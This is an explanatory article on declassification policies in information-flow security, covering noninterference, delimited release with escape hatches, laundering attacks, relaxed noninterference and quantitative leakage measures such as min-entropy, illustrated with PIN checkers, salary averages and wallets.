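# Declassification policies: how a system can release some secret information without releasing more

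## Why does a useful system have to break noninterference?

In computer security, declassification is the deliberate release of secret information to people who could not otherwise see it. A cash machine does this on a small scale whenever it accepts or refuses a PIN, and a statistical office does it when it publishes averages from confidential returns. A declassification policy states which of these releases a system may make. The subject is part of information flow, the study of where secrets can go once a program has read them.

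Access control, the usual way to protect data, determines which programs may open a file but not what they do with the contents afterwards. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a tax program that a user downloads to a home computer. The program needs the user's financial records to prepare the return, and it may also need to send billing information to its vendor. The user cannot easily tell whether the billing message contains some of the financial records. Monitoring the output is of limited help because the program could disguise the data, and detecting a leak afterwards is often too late. Researchers therefore analyse the program before it runs, which requires an exact definition of what it means not to leak. The standard definition is noninterference, which requires that changing the secret inputs never changes what outsiders see, and almost no useful program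 satisfies it.

### High and low data

The simplest setting labels data high if it is secret and low if an outside observer can see it. Real systems may have many levels, but two are enough to show the problem. Information may move from low to high, and the aim is to stop it from moving from high to low. In the short programs below, `h` is a high variable and `l` is a low one.

It can do so in two ways. An explicit flow copies the secret directly:

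`l := h`

An implicit flow passes through the control structure of the program, that is, through the choice of which instruction to execute:

`if h = 0 then l := 0 else l := 1`

The second program assigns only constants to `l`, yet anyone who reads `l` at the end knows whether `h` was zero. A program that did the same for each bit of a secret would copy the whole secret.

Implicit flows are hard to monitor because an instruction that does not run can reveal as much as one that does. Suppose that `l` starts at 0 and the program is `if h = 1 then l := 1`. If `h` is not 1, the program never assigns to `l`, so a monitor that checks assignments during the run has nothing to check. But an observer who sees that `l` is still 0 can infer that `h` is not 1. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, conclude that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible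 executions, and that no single execution can establish it. For the same reason, they argue for checking the program text in advance, since that check can cover branches that a given run skips.

### The definition of noninterference

The definition accordingly compares runs. A state gives a value to every variable in the program. Two states are low-equivalent if they agree on all low variables; their high variables may differ in any way. Write *s* ≈ *t* for "*s* and *t* are low-equivalent", and let *C*(*s*) be the final state when a deterministic program *C* starts in state *s*. Then:

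*C* satisfies noninterference if, for all states *s* and *t* from which *C* terminates, *s* ≈ *t* implies *C*(*s*) ≈ *C*(*t*).

A program fails if even one pair of low-equivalent states leads to different final values of the low variables. The program `l := h` fails on two states that both have `l` = 0, one with `h` = 0 and the other with `h` = 1. They are low-equivalent at the start, but the program ends with `l` = 0 in one case and `l` = 1 in the other. `h := l` passes because it never changes `l`. `if l = 0 then h := h + 1 else l := 5` also passes, because the choice of branch depends only on `l` and neither branch moves anything from `h` to `l`.

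Noninterference always guarantees secrecy relative to what an attacker is assumed to observe. The definition above covers only the final values of low variables, and only for runs that finish. The program `while h ≠ 0 do skip`, which loops forever unless `h` is zero, satisfies it, although an observer who notices that the program has stopped learns that `h` is zero. Running time can also reveal secrets. Smith describes a program that appears to do the same amount of work for every value of a secret, yet took twice as long on one server when the secret was 0, because of how the processor cached its data. Such leaks are very hard to prevent, and most work on information flow does not address them.

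The idea of comparing runs goes back to Cohen's *Information Transmission in Computational Systems* (1977). Cohen borrowed from information theory the principle that a channel transmits information when variety at the source produces variety at the destination. He said that a variable *b* strongly depends on a variable *a* over a sequence of operations if there are two starting states, differing only in *a*, from which the sequence produces different values of *b*. Other researchers had puzzled over programs such as `if a then b := x`, in which nothing seems to "flow" when *a* is false, and had given such cases special names. Cohen's definition covers them without a special clause because it compares runs instead of examining a single one. It also implies that if everyone already knows *a* is a particular constant, no program can transmit information from it.

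The name came five years later. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered systems in which several users issue commands. One group of users does not interfere with another if, for every sequence of commands, deleting all of the first group's commands leaves the output to the second group unchanged. In symbols, for a group *G*, every command sequence *w* and every user *u* in the second group,

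out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*),

where purge(*w*, *G*) is the sequence *w* without the commands of *G*. The version for programs varies the values of secret variables where this one deletes commands. Goguen and Meseguer did not suppose that every system should keep its groups entirely apart. They listed downgrading, another word for declassification, among the policies that their framework could express. They also declared one problem out of scope, namely what people may infer, by logic or statistics, from information that they are authorised to have.

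### Programs that must fail the test

Consider now a program that checks a PIN:

`if guess = pin then ok := 1 else ok := 0`

The variable `pin` is high. The variables `guess` and `ok` are low, since the person at the keypad types the first and sees the second. To test the program, choose two states that differ only in the PIN:

| | `pin` (high) | `guess` (low) | `ok` before (low) | `ok` after (low) |
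|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 1234 | 1234 | 0 | 1 |
| Second state | 7070 | 1234 | 0 | 0 |

The states are low-equivalent before the run and differ in `ok` after it, so the checker violates noninterference.

Even a failed log-in releases information, as Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification*, because the attacker learns that the attempted password is wrong. If the password is a four-digit PIN and the attacker starts with no idea of it, there are 10,000 candidates, and a refusal of 1234 leaves 9,999. The attacker still cannot tell whether the PIN is 7070 or 8080, since the system would refuse 1234 in either case. One refusal releases little information, and there are ways to measure that amount and add it up over many attempts.

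Any PIN checker violates noninterference, however well it is written, because its purpose is to tell right guesses from wrong ones. Under noninterference, the answer to the guess 1234 would have to be the same whatever the PIN was. The machine would then have to accept 1234 from every customer or reject it from everyone, including the customer whose PIN it is.

Average salaries raise the same difficulty. Let three salaries be high and their average low:

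`avg := (h1 + h2 + h3) / 3`

Salaries of 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 give an average of 40,000. If the third salary is 80,000 instead, the average is 50,000, so a change in secret data has changed public data. Smith gives the example of a census, where individual answers should stay private but the aggregates have to be public or the census is useless. Releasing the average, too, may reveal more than it appears to, because someone who already knows two of the three salaries can work out the third. Goguen and Meseguer had left this kind of inference aside.

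A third case is the sale of information:

`if paid ≥ price then out := secret`

Only `secret` is high. If the buyer has paid too little, the program does nothing, so the secret has no effect on `out`. Once the buyer has paid enough, two states with different secrets produce different outputs. Noninterference must hold for all states, so it rules out the whole program, including the sale that both parties want. Sabelfeld and Sands remark that noninterference "flatly rejects" programs of all three kinds. It also rules out encryption, because a ciphertext depends on the text it conceals.

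Relaxing noninterference to allow small leaks would not be enough. It would suit the PIN checker reasonably well, but Smith warns that it is difficult to tolerate small leaks without giving a malicious program a loophole through which to leak a great deal. It also would not suit the sale of information, where the buyer should receive the entire secret after paying but not even a single digit before. A policy therefore has to describe the intended release by something other than its size.

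### Marking a release

The usual starting point is an annotation in the program. In the notation of Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, a programmer writes

`l := declassify(h)`

and the program runs exactly as it would with `l := h`. The annotation changes only how the security analysis treats the assignment: it takes the value inside `declassify` to be low from then on. An analysis that rejects `l := h` can thus accept the annotated version. For the PIN checker, the programmer would write `ok := declassify(guess = pin)`, which marks the result of the comparison for release and leaves the PIN itself high.

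Programmers have used such annotations in substantial programs. Smith cites a program of about 4,500 lines that implements "mental poker", a protocol for playing cards without a trusted dealer. It is written in Jif, a version of Java with information-flow controls, and contains declassification statements, for example to treat encrypted data as low.

Such an annotation shows that a programmer meant to release something, but the release may still be unsafe. Sabelfeld and Sands describe declassification as a "hole" in the security policy, and an analysis that looks only for the annotation would accept both `declassify(guess = pin)` and `declassify(pin)`. Even a well-chosen release is open to laundering, in which a program uses a permitted release to get out a secret it was not meant for. For example, a program might pass plain text through a declassification intended only for encrypted data.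 How much this matters depends partly on who wrote the code. Smith considers declassification statements reasonable when the programmer is neither malicious nor incompetent. When software comes from an unknown source, it is unclear what, if anything, an analysis guarantees if it accepts every declassification statement in the code.

The danger also depends on what the attacker can do. A passive attacker only observes, while an active attacker also changes untrusted data or code and so may influence what the system releases. At a cash machine, a bystander who sees whether the machine accepts a customer's PIN is passive, and a thief who types in guesses is active. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may release at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase, for its logs. A passive reader of the logs sees the digits the shop chose. But an attacker who can choose the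 digits can ask for different ones at each purchase and assemble the whole number, although no single release exceeds the limit. Preventing this requires some account of integrity, the degree to which data or code is free from an attacker's influence.

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies along four dimensions: what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when it may happen. Menz, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) still use "what" for a policy under which a program may reveal whether a secret number is even or odd but not the number itself. Sabelfeld and Sands considered "how" and "why" as further dimensions but left both out. In their view, "how" reduces to some combination of what, where and when. For instance, one can treat a policy that permits release only through certain functions as a rule about places in the code or about the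 results those functions produce. They agree that the reason for a release matters a great deal, but say that it varies with the application and that designers have to settle it before anyone writes the code.

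## How can a policy state what may be released?

The policy in the earlier example lets a program reveal whether a secret number is even or odd, and nothing else about it. "Nothing else" is hard to specify because it covers every other fact about the number. The usual solution is to assume that the observer already knows the permitted fact, and to require noninterference for whatever remains unknown. If the observer knows that the number is even, the program's output must be the same for all even numbers.

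### Secrets that look alike

Sabelfeld and Sands describe an observer's knowledge of a secret by the pairs of values that the observer cannot tell apart. Someone who knows nothing about an integer cannot tell any two integers apart. Write All for the relation that links every integer with every other. Someone who knows the integer exactly can tell it from all others, and the matching relation, Id, links each integer only with itself. Knowledge of the parity lies in between:

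*m* Parity *n* if and only if *m* mod 2 = *n* mod 2,

where *m* mod 2 is the remainder when *m* is divided by 2. This relation puts 4 and 6 together and keeps 7 apart from both. All, Parity and Id are equivalence relations, which means that they sort the integers into classes whose members look alike. All has a single class, Parity has two, and Id has a separate class for every integer.

Now hold the public inputs fixed, and let *s*(*m*) be the public output of the program when the secret is *m*. The program releases at most the parity if

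for all *m* and *n*, *m* Parity *n* implies *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n*).

In other words, two secrets with the same parity must produce identical outputs. Four short programs show how the test works:

| Program | Output for `h` = 4 | Output for `h` = 6 | Output for `h` = 7 | At most the parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `l := 0` | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| `l := h mod 2` | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| `l := h mod 4` | 0 | 2 | 3 | No |
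| `l := h` | 4 | 6 | 7 | No |

Suppose a policy allows a program to release only the parity of a secret number. The program must give the same output for 4 and 6, because different outputs would reveal more than parity, but it may give a different output for 7. The program `l := 0` also satisfies the policy, which limits what may be released but doesn't require any release.

Noninterference is the special case in which the relation is All, which relates every secret to every other, so the output must be the same for all of them. At the other extreme, Id relates each secret only to itself, so every deterministic program meets the policy. A relation with fewer pairs allows a program to release more, and a program that meets a strict policy also meets every looser one. For example, a program that releases at most the parity of the secret also meets the policy that allows the remainder on division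 by 4.

The idea goes back to Cohen, whose 1977 paper also examined what happens when the starting values are restricted. If `a` lies between 0 and 7, the program `b := a div 20`, which divides and drops the remainder, transmits nothing, because the result is always 0. Cohen used such restrictions to prove that programs do not leak, by splitting the starting states into cases and showing that no information passed in any of them. But he warned that the split must not depend on the secret. If the cases are `a` true and `a` false, the program `if a then b := 0 else b := 1` transmits nothing within either case, yet `b` reveals `a`, because checking each case separately misses information about which case holds.

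This gap is useful for a release policy because a policy writer can choose cases that differ only in the fact they are willing to release. Cohen's selective dependency, published a year later, works this way. Sabelfeld and Myers explain in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* that it divides the possible secrets into groups and requires noninterference within each group. If the groups are the even and odd numbers, the policy is the one in the table. Sabelfeld and Sands note that selective dependency is equivalent to their relation-based account.

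One can also derive a policy from a program. In *Modelling declassification policies using abstract domain completeness*, Mastroeni and Banerjee (2011) take a policy that a program violates and generate counterexamples that expose the leak. They then loosen the policy just enough for the program to meet it. For `l := h mod 4` under the parity policy, the values 4 and 6 for `h` would be a counterexample, and the smallest sufficient release would be the remainder on division by 4. This shows the data's owner what the program releases, but the owner still has to decide whether to accept it.

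So far the observer has seen public outputs exactly. *Abstract Non-Interference* (Giacobazzi and Mastroeni, 2004) introduced abstract noninterference, which also covers observers who see only certain properties of public data, such as the sign of a number. *The PER Model of Abstract Non-Interference* (Hunt and Mastroeni, 2005) gives the example `l := |l| * sign(h)`, where `sign(h)` is 1 or −1. An observer who reads `l` exactly can usually tell the sign of `h`, while one who sees only the absolute value of `l` learns nothing about it. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni provide methods for finding the most precise observer who still learns no secret from a given program. Hunt and Mastroeni prove that the "narrow" version of the definition expresses the same policies as equivalence relations on inputs and outputs. The general version expresses more, because it can describe observers such as one who sees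 only the interval in which a set of results lies. All these guarantees depend on the real observer seeing no more than the modeled one.

### Escape hatches

An equivalence relation states a policy exactly, but a programmer also needs a convenient way to write it down and a tool to check it. Sabelfeld and Myers knew of no automatic check for selective dependency. Their alternative, delimited release, takes the policy from the program text. Each expression inside a `declassify` annotation is an escape hatch, and its value in the initial state may become public. Each escape hatch defines an equivalence relation that links two states if the expression has the same value in both. For example, `h mod 2` defines the parity relation.

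Let *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ be all the escape hatches in a program *C*, and let *e*(*s*) be the value of the expression *e* in state *s*. For two levels, high and low, the definition is:

*C* satisfies delimited release if, for all states *s* and *t* from which *C* terminates, *C*(*s*) ≈ *C*(*t*) whenever *s* ≈ *t* and *e*ᵢ(*s*) = *e*ᵢ(*t*) for every *i*.

The definition adds only a condition on the hatches to noninterference. If two low-equivalent starting states differ in the value of some hatch, the program may treat them differently, because the policy allows it to reveal that difference. If they agree on every hatch, an observer must not be able to tell the final states apart. Without any `declassify` annotations, there are no hatches, so the definition is the same as noninterference.

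The salary program from the previous section becomes:

`avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)`

It satisfies delimited release, because two starting states with the same average lead to the same final `avg`. If two employees exchanged salaries, the observer would see no difference. Now consider a program that first overwrites two of the salaries with the remaining one:

`h2 := h1; h3 := h1;`
`avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)`

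The annotation and the expression inside it are the same as before, but the program now publishes `h1`. This is laundering, and two starting states are enough to detect it:

| Salaries at the start | Average at the start | Published by the honest program | Published by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000; 40,000; 50,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 50,000; 40,000; 30,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

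The states agree on the escape hatch and on all low data, yet the attack produces different outputs, so it violates delimited release. This result depends on evaluating the escape hatch in the initial state. If the definition instead evaluated it when the program reaches the annotation, its value would be 30,000 in one run and 50,000 in the other. Because the runs would then differ in an escape hatch, the definition would permit the leak.

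The second example is an electronic wallet. The high variable `h` holds the money in the wallet, `k` is the public price of an item, and `l` is the public total spent so far:

`if declassify(h ≥ k) then (h := h − k; l := l + k)`

A purchase reveals whether the wallet contains enough money for the item. The program satisfies delimited release, because two states that agree on `k`, on `l` and on the answer to this question end with the same `l`. An attacker can put the same test inside a loop. If `h` is a number of `n` binary digits, the attack is:

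```
l := 0;
while n > 0 do
    k := 2^(n−1);
    if declassify(h ≥ k) then (h := h − k; l := l + k);
    n := n − 1
```

For example, a wallet whose amount is stored in three binary digits might contain 5. The loop first sets the price to 4. The wallet contains enough, so `h` falls to 1 and `l` rises to 4. At a price of 2, the wallet contains too little and nothing changes. At a price of 1, it contains enough, so `h` falls to 0 and `l` rises to 5, the original amount. Each pass reveals one binary digit, so finding the amount in a wallet that could hold any of about a million amounts would take only 20 passes.

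Delimited release rejects this program too. If `k` starts at 4, the hatch `h ≥ k` is true for a wallet containing 5 and for one containing 6, but the loop ends with `l` = 5 in the first case and `l` = 6 in the second. Although the expression appears only once in the program text, the loop evaluates it for several values of `h` and `k`, and the policy covers only the comparison between their initial values.

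Programmers therefore have to describe a release accurately. Sabelfeld and Myers give an example that, in a slightly shortened form, looks like this:

`h := h mod 2;`
`if declassify(h = 1) then l := 1 else l := 0`

A reader of the annotation would expect the observer to learn whether the secret is 1, but the observer actually learns whether it is odd. For example, starting values of 2 and 3 give different outputs, although neither is 1. If the programmer deletes the first line and writes `declassify(h mod 2 = 1)`, the program passes, and the annotation now describes what the observer learns.

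### Checking the program text

There are too many pairs of starting states to compare one by one, so Sabelfeld and Myers use a type system, a set of rules that a compiler applies to the text of a program. The standard rules track high data through assignments and branches and reject any flow to a low variable outside a `declassify` annotation. The new rules record two sets of variables for each piece of code: those the code may update (*U*) and those that occur inside its `declassify` expressions (*D*).

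When one piece of code follows another, the *U* of the earlier piece and the *D* of the later one must have no variable in common. A loop's body may run more than once, so the variables it updates must not occur in any `declassify` expression in the loop. These rules ensure that no variable changes before the program declassifies an expression that contains it. An escape hatch therefore has the same value when the program reaches it as it had at the start. Sabelfeld and Myers use this to prove that every program that passes the check satisfies delimited release.

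The salary attack fails the check because it updates `h2` and `h3` and then declassifies an expression that contains them. The wallet attack also fails, because its loop both updates `h` and `k` and declassifies `h ≥ k`. The honest wallet passes because it changes `h` only after the test.

The check also rejects some programs that satisfy the definition. One example is `h := h mod 2; l := declassify(h)`. The escape hatch is `h`, so the policy allows the program to release the entire secret, but the program releases only its parity. The type system still rejects it because `h` is updated before it is declassified. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* contain another example, a program that swaps two salaries and then publishes the average. The swap doesn't change the average, so the program satisfies delimited release, but it breaks the rule about updates.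 Rejecting these programs doesn't leak any information, and in both examples the programmer can avoid the rejection by rewriting the code.

### Conditions and alternatives

An escape hatch may combine high and low variables, which allows a policy to release a secret under some public conditions and withhold it under others. The sale of information from the previous section can use this hatch:

`declassify(if paid ≥ price then secret else 0)`

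The expression's value is 0 for every secret if the buyer has paid too little, and the secret itself otherwise, so the policy permits exactly the intended sale. Sabelfeld and Sands give a shorter example, `declassify(h * l)`, which releases `h` unless `l` is zero. The original selective dependency could not express these policies because it grouped the secret's values the same way whatever the public data were. Delimited release can express them because it relates whole states, including their public part.

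It cannot express a free choice between two secrets. Sabelfeld and Myers consider a program that releases either `h1` or `h2`, depending on a public variable:

`if l then l := declassify(h1) else l := declassify(h2)`

The program satisfies delimited release, but the policy lists both secrets as hatches, so it would also accept a program that released both. A hatch such as `if l then h1 else h2` would tie the choice to the initial value of `l`, but no set of hatches can express "either one, but not both". A policy that accepts a program releasing `h1` must distinguish any two states with different values of `h1`, and likewise for `h2`. A policy that accepts both programs therefore distinguishes states that differ in either secret, so it also permits releasing both. Sabelfeld and Myers suggest adding explicit alternatives to the policy language. Sabelfeld and Sands at first believed that abstract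 noninterference could express "at most one of these secrets", but later withdrew the claim.

### When a hash licenses the password

Sabelfeld and Myers apply their method to a log-in system that stores a hash of each password. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The system adds a public string, the salt, to the password before hashing it. Since the hash is meant to be public, the hashing routine contains a `declassify` annotation. An attacker might try to learn another secret `h` by using this routine in a loop, as in the wallet attack. The expression `sign(h − k + 1)` equals 1 exactly when `h ≥ k`, so comparing its hash with the hash of 1 almost certainly reveals whether `h ≥ k`. The type system rejects the loop because the loop both changes `h` and declassifies an expression that contains `h`.

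But there is a weakness in the definition itself, as Sabelfeld and Sands point out. An escape hatch serves only to determine which states look alike. If a function `f` is one-to-one, so that different inputs always give different outputs, then `f(h)` has the same value in two states exactly when `h` does. The hatches `f(h)` and `h` therefore define the same policy, and this program satisfies delimited release:

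`l := declassify(f(h)); l := h`

A policy that lets a program release `f(h)`, a value computed from the secret `h`, may also let it release `h` itself. This is harmless if `f` adds 1 to a number, since anyone who sees `h + 1` can work out `h`. But if `f` is a form of encryption that never turns two different texts into the same ciphertext, a policy meant to release the ciphertext also permits the program to publish the text.

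Hash functions can give the same result for different inputs, so they need not be one-to-one. Sabelfeld and Sands show that this offers little protection. Let `noncolliding(pwd)` be true if no other input has the same hash as `pwd`, and consider:

`l := declassify(hash(pwd)); if noncolliding(pwd) then l := pwd`

Suppose a policy allows a program to release the hash of a password. The program publishes the password itself if no other input has the same hash, and otherwise publishes only the hash. Two starting states with the same password hash then produce the same output, because either the passwords are identical or the program publishes only the hash. The program therefore satisfies delimited release, even though it reveals every password whose hash is unique.

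The definition, in effect, treats a fact as public if it follows logically from public data, however long it would take to work out. A real attacker who sees a hash may have to try an enormous number of passwords to find the right one. The type system of Sabelfeld and Myers still rejects both programs, because `l := h` and `l := pwd` copy high data to a low variable outside any annotation. It therefore gives programmers some protection beyond what the definition requires. Another tool could accept these programs and still be correct by the definition. The definition also has a problem with annotations in code that never runs.

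### Permitted functions

Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, tried to control how a program obtains the permitted information as well as what it obtains. In their system, a policy is a function that the program may apply to a secret, and the result of the function is public. A constant function releases nothing, while the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, releases everything. The policy for a password is the equality test

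*x* ↦ (*y* ↦ *x* = *y*).

This function takes the password and returns a test, which takes a public value *y* and checks whether it equals the password. The program may use the test any number of times but has no other access to the password.

A program can also carry out a permitted release in several steps. In one example, a program may release a secret only by comparing the last 64 bits of the secret's hash with a public value. The program computes the hash, extracts the 64 bits, and compares them with the user's input. The type system tracks which steps remain, and only the result of the comparison becomes public. If the program instead computes the remainder when the hash is divided by 3, the result stays secret because the policy doesn't permit that step.

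If a policy lets a program release a secret encrypted under any key, an attacker can supply his own key and decrypt the result. Li and Zdancewic therefore let policies refer to particular secrets, so that only encryption under the system's own secret key produces public data. Such policies can also make the sum of two secrets public while each secret remains classified as secret.

These policies can be written separately from the program. The owner of the data then decides what software from an unknown source may release, and the type system checks the code against that decision. In delimited release as Sabelfeld and Myers present it, the escape hatches are part of the code, although they note that one could require programmers to declare them separately.

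Relaxed noninterference is the guarantee that results. If a program passes the check and its result is public, then one can rewrite it, by a fixed list of rules, into the form

*f*(*n*₁(*σ*₁), …, *n*ₖ(*σ*ₖ)),

where each *σ* is a secret, each *n* is a function that the policy permits for that secret, and *f* contains no secrets at all. For the password, *f* is an ordinary public program that receives the equality test as its input.

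Such a program can still find the password by trying 0, then 1, then 2, and returning the first number that passes the test. Li and Zdancewic accept this because the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the password. That protects a long random password, but the program would find a four-digit PIN after at most 10,000 comparisons, which a computer makes almost instantly.

Sabelfeld and Sands examine what the policy means if one looks only at inputs and outputs. The policy maps each password to a test of whether the public value equals it. Any two different passwords, *m* and *n*, give different tests, because when the public value is *m*, the first test returns true and the second returns false. The policy therefore relates each password only to itself. This relation is Id, so the policy allows the same releases as the identity function. Under this interpretation, an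 owner who permits only equality tests has permitted the release of the whole password.

The guessing loop returns the password, so if equivalence depended only on results, the loop and the bare password would count as the same program. Any use of the password could then count as public, which Li and Zdancewic agree would be a poor guarantee. They deliberately use weaker rewriting rules that do not equate the two programs. The rules therefore accept a program that finds the password by guessing and reject one that prints it directly.

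Delimited release prevents repeated guessing from revealing the password because its hatch `guess = pwd` refers only to the value of `guess` in the initial state. A loop that changes `guess` after each failure violates the definition, and a program that compares the password with three guesses needs three hatches. The equality policy of Li and Zdancewic does not limit the number of guesses, so it differs from full release only in the time that guessing takes.

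Sabelfeld and Sands accept that this difference in speed is a good reason to distinguish the two policies. They object that relaxed noninterference does not explain which rewriting rules are right or what they guarantee. They report Li's suggestion that the rules should preserve running time, so that no program could extract a secret faster than by literally applying the permitted functions. The published rules do not preserve running time. For instance, they allow replacing a function call with the function's body, with the argument copied into it, so a computation that ran once may then run many times.

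## How much does a release give away, and what do repeated releases add?

Checking one guess against a password reveals almost nothing, but repeating the check for every possible guess reveals the whole password. The policies described so far specify which facts may become public, but not how much information those facts contain. Quantitative information flow measures each release, usually in bits, so that a policy can allow small leaks and forbid large ones. Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as an abstraction of "what", because a limit on quantity ignores what the information is about. A one-bit limit, for instance, allows a program to release either whether a salary is odd or even or the result of an HIV test.

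### Measuring one guess at a PIN

An observer starts with some uncertainty about a secret *X*, sees a public output *Y*, and ends with less uncertainty. The leak is the difference between the two amounts, so its size depends on how one measures uncertainty. Most of the work that Smith reviews in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* uses Shannon entropy:

H(*X*) = Σ P[*X* = *x*] · log₂(1 / P[*X* = *x*]),

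where the sum runs over all possible values *x* of the secret. This is the average number of bits that the most economical code needs to transmit *X*. If *n* values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *n*, so a random four-digit PIN has log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy of the secret given each output, averaged over the outputs. For a deterministic program, the leak works out as the entropy of the output itself.

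Smith proposes a measure tied to a particular threat, in which the attacker sees the output and then has one try at naming the secret. The vulnerability V(*X*) is the probability of the likeliest value, which is also the attacker's best chance before seeing anything. Min-entropy is log₂(1 / V(*X*)). Let V(*X*|*Y*) be the attacker's average chance after seeing the output. The leak is the loss of min-entropy:

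log₂(V(*X*|*Y*) / V(*X*)).

A leak of one bit means the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try has doubled. If the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leak is log₂ of the number of different outputs the program can produce.

Now let an attacker test one guess at a random PIN. The checker answers yes with probability 1/10,000 and no with probability 9,999/10,000, so the Shannon leak is

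(1/10,000) · log₂ 10,000 + (9,999/10,000) · log₂(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

For min-entropy, consider what the attacker can do afterwards. A yes reveals the PIN. A no leaves 9,999 candidates, and the attacker names one of them. The overall chance of being right is

(1/10,000) · 1 + (9,999/10,000) · (1/9,999) = 2/10,000.

Before the test it was 1/10,000, so the leak is 1 bit.

The figures differ by a factor of nearly 700 because they measure different things. Shannon entropy averages over what the attacker learns, and almost every time the attacker learns only that one of the 10,000 candidates is wrong. Min-entropy compares the attacker's chances of success before and after the test. One bit means that the chance doubles, so its importance depends on how large the chance was to begin with. Here the attacker is still wrong 9,998 times in 10,000 after the test.

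Further guesses raise the count of possible outcomes by one each, since the attacker either hits the PIN at that attempt or carries on. After *k* different guesses there are *k* + 1 outcomes:

| Guesses tested | Chance of naming the PIN afterwards | Shannon leak (bits) | Min-entropy leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.0044 | 2 |
| 99 | 100 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
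| 9,999 | Certain | 13.3 | 13.3 |

An attacker with unlimited guesses needs at most 9,999, because the last candidate needs no test. The two measures then agree, since nothing about the PIN remains unknown. Before that point, each additional bit of min-entropy leaked takes more guesses and raises the attacker's chance of success by more. The first guess leaks one bit, the next two together leak one more, and the last 5,000, which raise the attacker's chance from a half to certainty, also leak only one.

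### Similar leaks with very different dangers

Smith argues against Shannon entropy with a pair of programs. Take a secret `h` of 64 random binary digits. One program publishes the secret whenever it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise publishes the number 1. The other always publishes the last nine binary digits:

| Program | Shannon leak (bits) | Min-entropy leak (bits) | Chance of naming `h` afterwards |
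|---|---|---|---|
| `if h mod 8 = 0 then l := h else l := 1` | 8.2 | 61 | About 1 in 8 |
| `l := h mod 512` | 9 | 9 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

Measured by Shannon entropy, the program that publishes nine digits leaks slightly more. But it leaves the attacker with almost no chance of guessing the secret, while the program that tests for multiples of 8 reveals the whole secret one time in eight.

Two inequalities derive guarantees from a Shannon figure, but neither reliably shows how likely an attacker's first guess is to succeed. One gives a minimum for the average number of guesses an attacker needs. This minimum is enormous for the program that tests for multiples of 8, but an attacker can need a huge number of guesses on average and still have a good chance of succeeding on the first. The other, Fano's inequality, gives a minimum for the probability that the first guess fails, but this minimum can be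 far too low. For a program that publishes five digits of a random 32-digit binary number, the minimum is 81%, while the true probability is above 99.9999%. No one can strengthen this inequality much in general, because it is close to exact for programs like the one that tests for multiples of 8.

Smith acknowledges that min-entropy can also assign the same leakage to programs that pose different risks. A program that always publishes everything except the last three binary digits of `h` leaks 61 bits, the same as the program that tests for multiples of 8. An attacker allowed eight guesses is certain to find the secret with the first program, but eight guesses hardly help against the second. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, however, the second program may be more dangerous, because the attacker can tell from its output when a guess is safe.

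Gain functions make such differences part of the measure. A gain function *g*(*w*, *x*) gives the value to the attacker of taking action *w* when the secret is *x*. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain, and g-leakage is log₂ of the ratio of that gain after seeing the output to the gain before. If a correct guess is worth 1 and every other guess 0, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. To model the alarm, let a correct guess be worth 1, a wrong one 0, and silence 1/2. The attacker's expected gain is then 1/2 at the start. The program that tests for multiples of 8 raises it to 9/16, while the program that withholds three digits leaves it at 1/2, because a guess that succeeds one time in eight is worth less than silence. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) studies this expected gain under the name g-vulnerability.

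The choice of gain function matters for ordinary statistics too. Smith considers an election between two candidates in which each voter is equally likely to choose either. With six voters, publishing the tally raises an attacker's chance of guessing all six votes from 1/64 to 7/64, a leak of 2.8 bits. If the attacker cares only about one particular voter, the chance of guessing that vote rises from 1/2 to 42/64, or about 66%, a leak of 0.4 bits. For a voter who fears that an employer will guess their vote, the 66% is the relevant figure, even though the leak is smaller in bits.

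### Why the kind of question matters

The total also depends on what the attacker may ask. "Is the PIN 5000?" and "Is the PIN at least 5000?" each have two possible answers, so each leaks 1 bit of min-entropy from a random PIN. Fourteen "is it" questions have 15 possible outcomes and give the attacker a 15 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN. If the attacker can ask "at least" questions instead, fourteen well-chosen ones allow up to 16,384 outcomes, enough to identify any PIN. The loop in the electronic wallet found the balance by asking "at least" questions.

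Smith gives the same contrast between equality tests and comparisons as a reason for concern about adding up leaks. The sum of the bits is always a valid upper limit, since fourteen yes-or-no answers never multiply the attacker's chance by more than 2¹⁴. For equality tests, though, that limit is 14 bits, while the true leak is 3.9. Shannon entropy does better here because it gives 0.0015 bits for the equality test and 1 bit for the comparison, which shows at the first question which series will reveal more.

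### Secrets that take too long to guess

If equality tests reveal so little, a system might allow any number of them and rely on the attacker running out of time. Volpano and Smith (2000) justify such tests this way in *Verifying secrets and relative secrecy*. In their example, someone with a lost or stolen bank card can use a cash machine to check whether a given string is the PIN. They provide a type system for programs that may make such queries, and the guarantee has become known as relative secrecy.

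Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference* present the rule and a proof. They add an expression `match(guess, h)` to the language. It compares the two values, and its result counts as low even though `h` is high. Every other use of `h` obeys the usual rules. A program can still find any secret by brute force, using the guessing loop from the previous section.

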